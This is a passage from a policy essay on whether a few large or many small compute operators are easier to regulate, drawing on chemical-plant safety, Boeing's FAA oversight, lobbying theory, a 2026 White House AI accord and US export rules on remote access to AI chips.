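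Even frequent inspections would miss sites that nobody declares. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo made sarin in its own buildings with chemicals it had bought through front companies, and used it to kill more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The treaty was not yet in force, but the cult probably would not have declared its production anyway. A small team could cause a weakest-link harm in the same way with rented chips.

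A compute regulator could borrow the idea of classes. It might inspect sites every year if they can train the most capable models, and only rarely if they have a few thousand chips. It would then need many fewer examiners than in the earlier staffing example, but it would need a good reason to think the second group was less dangerous. The OPCW can judge a plant's risk by the chemicals it makes. One AI chip can do the same calculations as another, so a compute regulator would have to judge a site by how many chips it has and who uses them.

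### The explosion at West, Texas

On April 17, 2013, a fire broke out at the West Fertilizer Company in the small town of West, Texas. About 20 minutes later, some 30 tons of ammonium nitrate exploded, killing 15 people, 12 of them emergency responders, and injuring more than 260. The company stored the fertilizer in wooden bins in a wooden building without sprinklers.

Several agencies knew of the company, but none had looked closely at this danger. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which oversees workplace safety, had last inspected it in 1985 and fined it $30. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had fined it $2,300 in 2006 over its plan for preventing accidents. That plan covered ammonia, a toxic gas the company also sold, but not ammonium nitrate, which was not on the EPA's list of chemicals that required a plan.

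The company had told a Texas state agency that it had up to 270 tons of ammonium nitrate. It had not told the Department of Homeland Security, which ran a program to keep dangerous chemicals from terrorists and required sites with far smaller amounts to report. The department learned about the site from the news. The two agencies could have found the omission by comparing their lists. In 2014 the Government Accountability Office reported that more than 1,300 sites had declared ammonium nitrate to the department, and that the total number of sites with the chemical was unknown because not every site had reported.

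The company also had only $1 million of liability insurance, while the damage was well over $100 million, a severe case of Shavell's judgment-proof problem.

Congress let the law behind the Homeland Security program, Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, expire on July 28, 2023. Until then the program covered about 3,200 high-risk sites. The agency that ran it said its inspectors had found at least one security gap in more than a third of their visits. After the law expired, the agency could offer advice but could not inspect a site without the owner's consent or require the site to report its chemicals. Congress had not renewed the law by the end of 2025. OSHA, the EPA and the states kept their own rules, which deal mostly with accidents rather than theft or attack.

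A register of compute operators could have the same problem. A power company, a customs office and a chip supplier may each have records of a neocloud, but a regulator will learn of it only if somebody combines them.

### Whether large chemical firms behave better unprompted

In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The plant belonged to a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide. The Chemical Manufacturers Association responded in 1988 with Responsible Care, a code on safety, pollution and dealings with neighbors that all its members had to adopt. The association had no outside auditors at first and did not expel companies for breaking the code.

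King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the program reduced pollution. They used the toxic releases that American factories must report to the EPA, for about 3,600 chemical plants owned by some 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and, because large plants release more than small ones, predicted each plant's releases from its industry and number of employees. A plant's score was the difference between its actual and predicted releases. The researchers compared how the scores of members and other companies changed over time.

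Larger companies, those with well-known names, and those that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to belong to the program. After it began, members improved more slowly than nonmembers. King and Lenox suggest that companies could hide behind the program's good name because nobody punished those that did nothing.

Later work by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger supports this result but adds an exception. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013) found that members' plants released about 16% more toxicity-weighted pollution than they would have outside the program. But *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013) found that the program cut accidents at members' plants by roughly two-thirds. An explosion destroys the company's own equipment and can kill its workers, while most of the harm from pollution falls on other people.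 A large compute operator might likewise follow a voluntary code on security and neglect one on checking customers.

In *Motivating Management*, Gunningham, Thornton and Kagan (2005) asked managers why they complied at chemical companies, most of them large, and at small and medium-sized electroplating firms, which coat metal parts and produce toxic waste. Most of the chemical companies went well beyond what the law required. Their managers talked about reducing risk and about their "social license to operate", meaning the tolerance of neighbors, customers and the public. A company without that tolerance may struggle to get permits.

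The electroplaters worried much more about inspections and penalties. Years of inspections had given them a general sense that regulators would eventually catch violators, and this mattered more to them than any particular fine. Almost half of all the managers also said that complying was the right thing to do.

These are managers' own accounts, and few managers would tell an interviewer that they complied only because they had to. The two groups also differ in visibility as well as size. A chemical plant has tanks and flares that frighten its neighbors, while an electroplater may occupy an ordinary workshop that few people notice. The large companies' good behavior may therefore depend on public attention as much as on size. It may also depend on regulation, since people can only object to pollution they know about, and much of what Americans know about it comes from the reports that companies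 must file on their releases.

The same three researchers surveyed 233 firms in several industries for *General Deterrence and Corporate Environmental Behavior* (2005). About 89% could name some penalty against another company, and 63% had done something about their own compliance after hearing of one. Many firms that already complied took such news as reassurance that they were not foolish to do so. A regulator overseeing many small compute operators could therefore increase the effect of each case by publicizing it.

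These studies only partly favor large firms. Large chemical companies seem to need less prompting on matters that the public notices or that threaten their own plants. On other matters, the industry's biggest companies, which had joined a voluntary program, did no better than the companies outside it.

### Finding data centers from a distance

If a regulator could detect compute from afar, as scientists detected CFC-11, the number of operators would matter less. Data centers do leave traces, and *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil and colleagues, 2024) lists satellite images and energy monitoring among the ways a government could look for undeclared sites without entering them.

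Satellite images work well for the largest sites. They show the buildings, electrical substations and cooling units on the roofs or beside the walls. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the number and size of the cooling units roughly indicate how much power the site can use. Epoch AI estimates the capacity of large data centers this way and checks the result against building permits and company statements. Construction also takes many months, so an analyst has time to notice a new site before it opens.

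Small sites are much harder to find. Suppose an operator hides 200,000 H100s, about 1% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. At 1.4 kilowatts each, the chips need 280 megawatts, and a single site of that size would be hard to miss. If the operator spread them over 100 sites, each site would have 2,000 chips, almost three times the number in BIS's rule. Each would need 2.8 megawatts, about as much as a medium-sized factory, and would fit into an ordinary warehouse.

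Power companies have better information than satellites provide, because they meter every customer. A data center may use nearly the same amount of electricity day and night, which few offices or shops do. Malaysia's national power company found almost 14,000 places that had stolen electricity to mine cryptocurrency between 2020 and mid-2025, according to the country's energy ministry, and many of them were small. But those miners had bypassed their meters, and a power company can notice when it delivers more electricity than it bills for. A neocloud that pays its bills would not stand out that way. The power company would have to search its records for unusual customers, and the search would also turn up refrigerated warehouses, legal cryptocurrency mines and data centers with no AI chips.

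Monitoring CFC-11 in the atmosphere also had advantages that don't apply to compute. CFC-11 has no natural source, and almost nobody was allowed to make it, so any unexplained increase was suspicious. It stays in the air for about half a century and spreads around the world, so a station on a mountain in Hawaii could pick up emissions from Asia. Electricity use leaves no lasting trace, and most of it is legal. Each generation of chips also does more computing per megawatt, so a regulator would have to know which chips a building holds to estimate its computing from its electricity use.

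The closest equivalent of the global CFC measurement is a count of chips. A regulator could add up the chips that manufacturers have sold, subtract those that have worn out, and compare the result with what registered operators declare. If 20 million H100-equivalents were still in use and operators declared 18 million, 2 million would be unaccounted for. The regulator would not know where they were, just as the stations at first showed only that CFC-11 emissions had risen somewhere in the north. The error in the count could also be as large as the gap, as the wide range of Epoch AI's smuggling estimate suggests.

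Remote data would be most useful for checking what known operators report. A site with 100,000 declared H100s should use up to about 140 megawatts. If the power company regularly delivers 200 megawatts, an inspector has a reason to visit. A large operator with a few big sites is easy to check, and even a small one would find it hard to hide a tenfold difference between its expected and actual power use.

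No satellite or meter can identify the customer, though. A data center uses about the same power whether it trains a model for a registered company or for a front company under sanctions. Power use is also an uncertain guide to the type of work. Large training runs can make it rise and fall sharply as thousands of chips start and stop together, but operators smooth out these swings to protect their equipment and the grid. In China, investigators had to talk to factory managers to learn what the CFC-11 was for. A compute regulator would similarly need the operator's customer records and the authority to ask for them.

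## Why a few large operators can also be harder to regulate

A regulator with the authority to demand an operator's records still needs truthful answers and political support when it acts on them. A few very large companies may be able to keep it from getting either. They can lobby more effectively than small ones and know far more about their own machines than any official. They may also become so important that a government won't punish them. Their failures also hurt more people.

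### When lobbying pays

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why large groups often fail to act on a shared interest. Each member benefits from the others' efforts whether or not it contributes, so most don't contribute. A small group has less of this problem, especially if one member is big enough to gain even if it pays the whole cost itself.

Suppose a rule would cost compute operators $1 billion in total, in proportion to their compute, and a $50 million campaign would defeat it. Google, with about a quarter of the world's AI compute, would save $250 million, so it would gain even if it paid for the whole campaign. If 200 equal operators shared the compute, each would save $5 million, and none would pay for the campaign alone. Even if the rule were worth $2 billion to Americans, each would gain only about $6, so few would have reason to campaign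 for it.

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often want regulation because a government can do things for them that they can't do themselves, such as keeping out new competitors. In the earlier example, $4 million of fixed compliance work took about 10% of a small operator's revenue and almost none of a large one's. A hyperscaler might support a rule requiring such work because it would burden neoclouds much more.

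In *Concentrated Industry Power Is Shaping AI*, Myers West applies this kind of argument to AI. She writes that the largest technology companies have more economic power than many nations and have used it against policies that threaten their business. She argues that because governments have not coordinated their regulation of AI, the companies have been able to create their own forums for setting standards, which have in practice become the center of the industry's governance. Her short essay gives no cases.

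But small firms can also be politically strong. Stigler himself found that states where more farmers owned trucks allowed heavier trucks, even though farmers are a large group. America's savings and loans were also small, and they helped write the law that governed their supervision. Two hundred neoclouds spread over forty states could lobby many members of Congress.

Large companies also disagree with each other. In 2024 Google complained to the European Commission that Microsoft's license terms made it more expensive to run Microsoft software on rival clouds. A regulator can learn a lot from such complaints, because a competitor has the engineers and the motive to find evidence.

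People also allege regulatory capture more often than they prove it. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, the editors of *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), say that anyone who alleges it should show that a policy departed from the public interest and that the industry caused this. By that standard, the FCC's decision to drop its security rules for phone carriers is suspicious but not proven to be capture.

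### Boeing's employees and the FAA

A regulator can watch a company closely and still not understand what it makes. Boeing and Airbus sell most of the world's large airliners. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, lets a unit of Boeing employees do much of the work of checking that the company's planes meet the rules. These employees legally represent the FAA, but Boeing pays them.

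The FAA lets Boeing employees act on its behalf because Boeing has the expertise. The agency has roughly 400 certification engineers and Boeing has 40,000 to 45,000 engineers, according to View from the Wing's *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power*, a blog post that defends the practice. The FAA office that dealt with Boeing's unit had 47 staff for the 1,500 Boeing employees who acted for the agency, or about one for every 32, according to The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight*.

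In 2017 the FAA approved the 737 MAX, a new version of Boeing's best-selling plane. Its new software, MCAS, pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. The plane had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one. In October 2018 a faulty reading triggered MCAS more than 20 times on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, until the plane crashed. An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in March 2019 after a similar failure. The two crashes killed 346 people.

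In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, a flight-control system on the 737 MAX. The FAA group they dealt with, which decides how much training airline pilots need, left MCAS out of its report. Prosecutors charged only one of the two pilots, and a jury acquitted him.

After the first crash, FAA staff wrote a report on MCAS. Managers were still reviewing it when the second plane crashed, and then abandoned it as "overtaken by events", The Columbian reported.

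*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, followed an 18-month investigation. It blamed the model's two crashes on Boeing's faulty assumptions and lack of openness, and on "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA, which it attributed to regulatory capture. The FAA and Boeing maintained that the 737 MAX had complied with the rules. The committee's staff concluded that the rules themselves had failed, because two planes of a compliant model had crashed within five months.

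The Democratic majority's staff wrote that report alone, and its evidence of capture can be read another way. Forty-seven officials could miss a dangerous design without wanting to please Boeing. *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, by the inspector general of the Department of Transportation, which includes the FAA, emphasized process instead, as its title suggests. But the delegated work did create a conflict of interest. In a 2016 Boeing survey that the House committee obtained, 39% of respondents who acted for the FAA reported undue pressure.

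### What the FAA changed

In 2019 the FAA stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for the MAX. These certificates are the last step in production and confirm that a finished plane is safe to fly. In December 2020 Congress gave the FAA more control over which Boeing employees may represent the agency and prohibited Boeing from interfering with their work. In 2022 the FAA also stopped letting Boeing issue the certificates for the 787, a larger model, because of production defects.

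On January 5, 2024, a panel blew off a three-month-old Alaska Airlines MAX six minutes after takeoff. Everyone survived. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, found that four bolts were missing. Factory workers had opened the panel for a repair without recording it, so nobody inspected it after they closed it, according to the NTSB's *Boeing's Inadequate 'Training, Guidance and Oversight' Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025). The board also found that the FAA had failed to make Boeing fix "repetitive and systemic" problems in how the company removed parts.

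By the time this plane left the factory, the FAA had taken back from Boeing the job of issuing an airworthiness certificate for every new MAX. That did not help it catch a mistake that was missing from Boeing's records. A compute regulator that reviewed a hyperscaler's customer files with its own staff would have the same difficulty detecting a customer who was not in them.

The Department of Transportation's inspector general concluded in 2024 that the FAA's oversight of Boeing's production was "not effective". AIN's *DOT IG* (2024) reports that the agency did not use data to decide what to audit and did not design its audits to give a full picture. DOT Office of Inspector General (2024) made 16 recommendations. It also criticized FAA officials for trying in August 2023 to give Boeing back its authority over certificates. The officials had no objective criteria, problems with the 737 were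 increasing, and the decision on the 787 rested on three inspections, according to View from the Wing.

The FAA's next attempt was more careful. After the 2024 accident it limited Boeing to 38 new MAX planes a month, a cap that has since risen to 47 (Werner, 2026, *FAA Says Boeing Can Decide Whether Or Not Its Planes Are Safe*). From September 2025 Boeing and the FAA issued certificates in alternate weeks. Inspectors found comparable quality in both sets of weeks over eight months, so the agency let Boeing issue all the certificates again from July 20, 2026 (FAA, 2026). The FAA still inspects the factories. Boeing also has to pass an FAA audit before it can deliver planes from a new 737 assembly line (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026, *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle*).

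The alternating weeks were a fair test of who should sign the certificates. But they can't show how Boeing behaves when nobody is comparing results, and they tested only the end of the production line, whereas MCAS was a design fault.

The FAA struggled to regulate Boeing because it had too few people who could tell when the company was wrong. This can happen to a regulator of any industry with complicated products. Breaking Boeing into twenty companies would not have given the FAA more expertise, and its engineers would have had to understand the designs of twenty companies instead of one. Flying also became far safer in the decades when Boeing and Airbus came to dominate the market.

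Some compute rules would put a regulator in a better position than the FAA, because an official can count chips and hours without being as skilled as the operator's engineers. But judging whether a hyperscaler's security would stop a foreign intelligence service is more like judging a flight control system, which takes more expertise.

### Too important to punish

The FAA was slow to ground the Boeing 737 MAX. After the first crash, it estimated that about 15 more of the planes could crash over the life of the fleet without a fix, but it let them keep flying while Boeing worked on one. China grounded the MAX the day after the second crash, and the European Union did so a day later. The FAA waited one more day, saying that it needed evidence linking the crashes.

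Prosecutors were cautious too. The 2021 settlement cost Boeing about $2.5 billion, most of it compensation for its airline customers, and deferred the criminal charge. In 2024 the Justice Department decided Boeing had broken the settlement's terms. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the deal, and in 2025 the department dropped the case in return for about $1.1 billion more in payments and investments. In March 2025, while the case was still open, the Pentagon chose Boeing to build its next fighter jet.

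A conviction could have barred Boeing from government contracts, and few other companies can build fighter jets. The Justice Department cited the risk of losing at trial, so the outcome doesn't prove that Boeing's importance saved it. But the government had an obvious reason to be lenient, as it had with HSBC.

AI companies may already have reached this position. Pringle quotes the argument that investment in AI is such a large share of the economy that the companies "became too big to fail almost instantly in 2023". She also cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI-related spending accounted for almost one percentage point of US growth in the first half of 2025, and that the economy would barely have grown without it.

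"Too big to fail" originally described banks that a government would have to rescue. A compute operator is easier to let fail than a bank, because its customers can't start a run on it and a bankruptcy court can sell its data centers to someone who will keep them running. Pringle reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has also insisted that the government won't become a "liability shield" for technology companies.

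A government that relies on data center construction for growth may hesitate to slow it down with strict rules. But this pressure comes from the total investment and would be about the same if 200 companies were building the data centers. In *Too Many to Fail* (2007), the economists Viral Acharya and Tanju Yorulmazer showed that a government may also rescue small banks if many of them fail together. US regulators, for example, could not afford to close hundreds of insolvent savings and loans.

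### One failure, many victims

On October 20, 2025, a software fault in Amazon's data centers in Virginia disrupted apps, banks and websites around the world for most of a day. The same fault at a small operator would have affected far fewer customers. Spies also gain more from breaking into a large company, as the hacking group Salt Typhoon did with the biggest phone carriers.

Suppose every operator has a 2% chance of a serious failure each year. On average, the world loses the same share of its compute whether it has five equal operators or 200. With five, there is about a 10% chance each year that at least a fifth of all compute fails. With 200, at least 40 operators would have to fail in the same year for that to happen, which is almost impossible if the failures are independent. But the chance that at least one of the 200 fails is about 98%.

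Whether many operators or five are safer depends on the harm. Many are safer if the danger is that hospitals and banks all lose service at once. Five are safer if one failure is enough to cause the harm, as with the theft of a dangerous model, provided that the same models aren't on all five.

However, many small operators may also fail at the same time. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers belonging to thousands of organizations. Neoclouds mostly run Nvidia's chips and drivers, so one flaw in either could affect many of them. A regulator could also require large operators to separate their regions better, which would reduce the damage from a failure without changing who owns the compute.

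### Operators that check their own AI labs

Google, Meta and xAI both own compute and develop frontier models. Microsoft and Amazon have invested heavily in OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent compute from them. Heim and colleagues warn that in both situations the operator and the developer have an unusually strong incentive to "collude on false reporting", because both profit from rapid progress in AI.

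In the earlier compliance model, the large operator had $1 billion at stake and paid $40 million to comply, so it obeyed if it thought its chance of getting caught was above 4%. Suppose the rule requires it to report a very large training run, and the government then reviews the run, causing a delay that costs the developer $300 million. If the operator also owns the developer, it bears that cost too, and the threshold rises to 34%. If it owns a quarter of the developer, it bears $75 million of the cost, and the threshold is about 12%.

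Cloud companies and AI developers can be tied by more than ownership. In January 2025, staff of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two main US competition authorities, reported on the partnerships of Microsoft, Amazon and Google with OpenAI and Anthropic. The cloud companies had received rights to some of the developers' revenue, and the developers had to spend much of the money invested in them on their partners' clouds.

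Heim and colleagues propose that outsiders examine these operators more closely, that the operators report more, and that a whistleblower scheme be set up to help expose false reports. In the longer term, they suggest, governments could adopt prudential rules to keep operators fit to check their customers, much as banking rules keep banks sound enough to do their job. An operator that broke the rules could lose its operating license or its access to the newest chips. The rules should also make operators sufficiently independent of their customers, and competition law could limit the closest partnerships.

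The whistleblower scheme would be cheap, but only a few dozen people at an operator may know enough to report anything. It is also hard to make a group inside a company independent. The FAA describes Boeing's unit as independent, yet many of its members felt pressure. Losing access to new chips would be a stronger threat than most fines, since a developer that can't buy chips falls behind its rivals. A government could cut off the supply through Nvidia, though this would be harder to do to Google, which designs its own chips.

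The remedies may matter less for developers that rent from several companies. Anthropic rents from Amazon, Google and xAI, so regulators could check its reported total against all three companies' records. xAI also competes directly with Anthropic, so it has little reason to help it hide a training run. Google's and Meta's own labs have no outside supplier for most of their work.

### The White House accord

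On September 29, 2026, the leaders of Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Under the one-page accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, each company should have internal controls on what its models can do, a team that tests the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee them.

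The government could hardly have gathered hundreds of companies for this. It also followed up quickly, meeting the signatories again on December 3 and agreeing on dates, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies are to form their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of December 2026, and have minimum standards in place by the end of January 2027.

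But nobody can enforce the accord in court. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official compares it with the agreements his team negotiated at the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign investments for security risks. By law, those agreements have to be effective, verifiable and enforceable. The accord's signatories only "believe" that each company "should" adopt the controls, and the one thing they say they "will" do is meet regularly to set standards. The FTC can sue companies that deceive the public, but it would be hard to show that a company broke a promise about the controls when the accord states only a belief about them.

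The companies also choose their own auditors. The accord does not provide for a government-appointed auditor or a common way of testing models, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Boeing's unit at least had legal duties to the FAA, which could withdraw the unit's authority.

The accord also covers little of what a compute regulator would want. Its controls concern a company's own models and do not include checks on customers who rent chips. Google, Meta and xAI held about 39% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, which held about a third, are outside the accord. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, attended the meeting but did not sign.

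With so few companies, the government could have noticed a refusal and penalized it, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic, but it chose not to. The accord mentions that its steps could later become law. Legislators would then be dealing with six companies that have already built the controls and would find it awkward to claim that such controls are impossible.

### Should governments protect concentration?

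If a few large operators are easier to supervise, a government might be tempted to keep the market concentrated, although competition authorities usually want more competition.

In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman argue against concentration. Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate cloud computing, and the professors expect such a market to bring high prices, favoritism toward the companies' own products and too much political influence. They think lawsuits over past conduct are too slow and give the companies time to entrench their power. They prefer rules set in advance, such as a duty to serve all customers on equal terms, or structural separation, which would stop a company from owning both a cloud business and the AI products that depend on it. Governments could also offer computing services themselves.

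These proposals would not necessarily produce hundreds of operators. The professors take many of their tools from railroad and utility law, and governments have often accepted having only a few companies in those industries and regulated them strictly. Structural separation would also remove the conflict of interest that worries Heim and colleagues, since no operator would be checking its own AI lab.

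Others argue that a few licensed companies are safer. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the Senate in 2023 that a government agency should license the most capable models, and Heim and colleagues suggest that governments might license compute operators as they do operators of critical infrastructure. A regulator can revoke a license, and a company may be more careful to keep its license if the limited number makes each one valuable.

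Supporters can also argue that having fewer competitors reduces the pressure to cut corners. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models teams that compete to build a powerful AI first and can go faster by taking fewer precautions. In the model, adding teams can make a disaster more likely, especially if taking risks matters more to winning than skill does. But the model is about developers, and an operator that rents chips to all of them isn't competing to build the AI first.

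The 737 MAX also shows that two companies are enough for a dangerous race. According to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020), House investigators found that competition with Airbus's new A320neo had pushed Boeing to cut costs. A fixed number of licenses gives the companies that hold them the protection from new competitors that Stigler expected industries to seek. Once the public depends on the few licensed companies, revoking a license becomes nearly as hard as convicting a large bank.

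A government can regulate the large operators strictly and still open the market to smaller competitors. Heim and colleagues expect their proposals to have little effect on competition, because the rules would apply only to operators that can host the largest AI projects and to customers whose projects cost tens of millions of dollars or more. This would exempt most small companies, including a neocloud with a few thousand chips, which may be enough for the kind of harm that can happen when even one operator is lax.

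Competition authorities are already trying to make the cloud market more competitive. In July 2025 a panel of the UK's Competition and Markets Authority found that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30% to 40% of British spending on cloud infrastructure, and that fewer than 1% of customers switched each year. The panel recommended that the authority consider using new powers to set special rules for both companies. In November 2025 the European Commission began investigating whether the two companies' cloud services should come under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law for the most powerful technology platforms. The FTC has been investigating Microsoft, including its cloud business, since about the end of 2024.

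From January 2027, the EU's Data Act bars cloud companies from charging customers for moving to a competitor. Easier switching would help a compute regulator in some ways. Customers could leave an operator that neglected their security, so a bad reputation would hurt it more, and a government could drop a supplier that broke the rules. But customers could also switch to avoid identity checks, unless the next operator had to make the same ones.

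Competition law could also obstruct safety agreements. If the accord's signatories agreed to delay their next models until the controls worked, a court might treat this as a conspiracy among competitors to hold back a product. They could avoid the problem if a regulator ordered the delay or Congress wrote an exemption, but either would require the kind of law that the accord postponed.

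## Frontier compute now, and if it were spread over hundreds of operators

Heim and colleagues would exempt a neocloud with a few thousand chips, and the first American rules on compute did not cover such companies either. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to require anyone who owned or was building a very large cluster to report its location and computing power. The order defined such a cluster as a set of linked machines in one data center with a theoretical speed above 10^20 operations a second. Reaching that speed takes roughly 50,000 to 100,000 H100s, depending on the numerical precision of the calculations.

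In September 2024 BIS proposed to collect these reports every quarter, along with reports on training runs of more than 10^26 operations. It estimated that no more than 15 companies were above the thresholds. Together they would have filed about 60 reports a year, few enough for one official to read.

The Commerce Department's January 2024 proposal on identifying foreign customers had no size threshold, since a foreign hacker can do damage from any provider's servers. It would have covered at least hundreds of companies, because small web hosts rent out infrastructure too. Commerce had finished neither rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

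### One authorization for trusted operators

In January 2025, days before Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required a license to send advanced AI chips almost anywhere in the world, with easier terms for operators that BIS had vetted. *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (BIS, 2025) describes two kinds of vetting. Companies headquartered in the United States or a close ally could apply for a universal authorization, which let them build data centers in most countries without a license for each shipment. Companies from most other countries could apply for a national authorization, which covered one country and limited how many chips they could install there.

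Applicants for either had to show that their ownership, staff and supply chain were secure and that they met the strictest level of FedRAMP. BIS also had to decide who should apply when one company owned the building, another guarded it and a third owned the chips. BIS chose the chip owner and required it to name the other companies.

A company with the universal authorization had to keep at least 75% of its AI compute in the United States and allied countries, and could place no more than 7% in any other single country. For most other countries, BIS set a national limit of about 50,000 H100s through 2027, which all the companies without an authorization would have shared. Orders totaling up to 26.9 million TPP per customer per year, or about 1,700 H100s, needed no license, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

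The burden would therefore have fallen on medium-sized operators, which were too big for the exemption and would have struggled to afford the authorization. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally rescinded it in November 2026. The idea of trusted operators survives in the rules for the United Arab Emirates, where chips can go without a license if the buyer and all the users are on a list of approved companies, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026).

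### The export rule of November 2026

The AI Diffusion Rule mostly dealt with who could own chips, while its replacement also deals with who can rent them. Companies based in China could not legally buy the most advanced American chips but apparently could rent them in other countries, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, is intended to stop "certain foreign actors from leveraging advanced computing power based on U.S. technology".

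A supplier needs a license if it knows that a data center will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. BIS decides each application on its merits.

According to the National Law Review, 758 H100s, 334 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips or 223 B300s would exceed the limit. Five of Nvidia's 72-chip B200 racks would be enough. At $2 an hour each, 758 H100s would cost a customer about $13 million a year, which means many neoclouds could have a customer over the limit. The 2023 reporting threshold was roughly 65 to 130 times higher.

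The rule adds together the compute of linked data centers, which Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) describes as facilities with a physical or digital connection that lets them share resources, balance work and copy data. Suppose a Malaysian operator rents 500 H100s at each of two linked sites to a subsidiary of a Chinese company. Each site provides about 7.9 million TPP, which is below the limit, but together they provide 15.8 million.

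If the operator instead rented 500 H100s to each of two unrelated Chinese companies, it would be hard to say whether it needed a license, because the rule does not clearly settle whether to add separate customers together, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) suggests that operators with several sites consider keeping the compute that serves such customers separate from the rest. This would also make inspections easier.

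### The customer's customer

A Chinese company could rent through a firm in a third country, so the rule covers more than the operator's direct customer. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), it also applies when the direct customer trains models for a company on the restricted list, takes part in the training or provides models to that company. An operator that rents to a Singaporean developer therefore needs to know something about the developer's own clients.

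Chip sellers have to do much of the checking. The rule treats a data center's failure to answer as the least favorable answer, so a seller gains nothing by not asking. Sellers who ship without a license must also tell the buyer that a later change of use would need one, according to the National Law Review.

Operators already serving restricted companies above the limit have 90 days to get a license. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer puts the deadline at February 17, 2027, and warns that an operator must have the license by then, not just have applied. The rule does not specify what happens to an operator that applies on time and gets no answer.

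The rule makes an exception for systems that only recommend products or content, such as those of shops and social media companies. Systems that generate text, images or software do not qualify. Katten advises operators to confirm that they can use the exception, since the rule's introduction suggests that recommendation systems will also need a license after 90 days.

### The exclusion for American companies

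The Bureau of Industry and Security has a separate license requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because it sees "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion" there. This brings the number of countries with such a requirement to about 45. The exclusion for recipients with US headquarters also covers foreign subsidiaries of American companies. According to Katten, the company that ships the chips must file its monthly report by the first business day of the month after the transaction.

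The exclusion works much like the universal authorization of 2025, but without the vetting. Operators qualify by nationality, regardless of their size or the quality of their security. A new American neocloud with weak controls can receive chips in Johor without the license that a large Singaporean operator with good controls would need. There is still a practical reason for the exclusion, since an American court can punish Microsoft if it diverts chips in Malaysia, and American officials can demand its records.

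American operators still need a license to serve a Chinese company above the 12 million TPP limit, because the exclusion covers only the five-country requirement. The president has recently talked about restricting the data centers that American companies run abroad, though the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer says it is unclear what policy might follow.

### What the rule leaves out

The rule doesn't cover data centers in the United States, because chips installed there have not left the country. This is a large gap, since more than half of the world's data center capacity is in the United States. If an operator in Johor needs a license to rent 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company, the company could try to rent them in Virginia instead, and the new rule would not stop it. The 2024 customer identification proposal would have covered the Virginia operator.

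The legal basis may also be weak. BIS had previously advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to its export rules, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law to regulate remote access. If a court agreed that it did, BIS would still control chip shipments but might lose its power over who rents chips already installed.

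BIS has also reinterpreted an older control. Since 2023, it has required a license to send advanced chips abroad "for an entity" headquartered in China. BIS now reads this to include any case where such a company remotely uses more than half of a data center's computing capacity, and maintains that the control always meant this. It encourages companies that broke the rule under this reading to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about earlier deals "contestable". An operator that thought its contracts were legal now has to decide whether to report itself, and a small operator may not have a lawyer who is aware of the issue.

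BIS enforces the rule but did not draft it alone. The bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing and directing it. The rule also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter export controls. This lets the US government put pressure on Malaysia, for example, even if it can't watch every operator there.

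### Cloud companies under financial regulators

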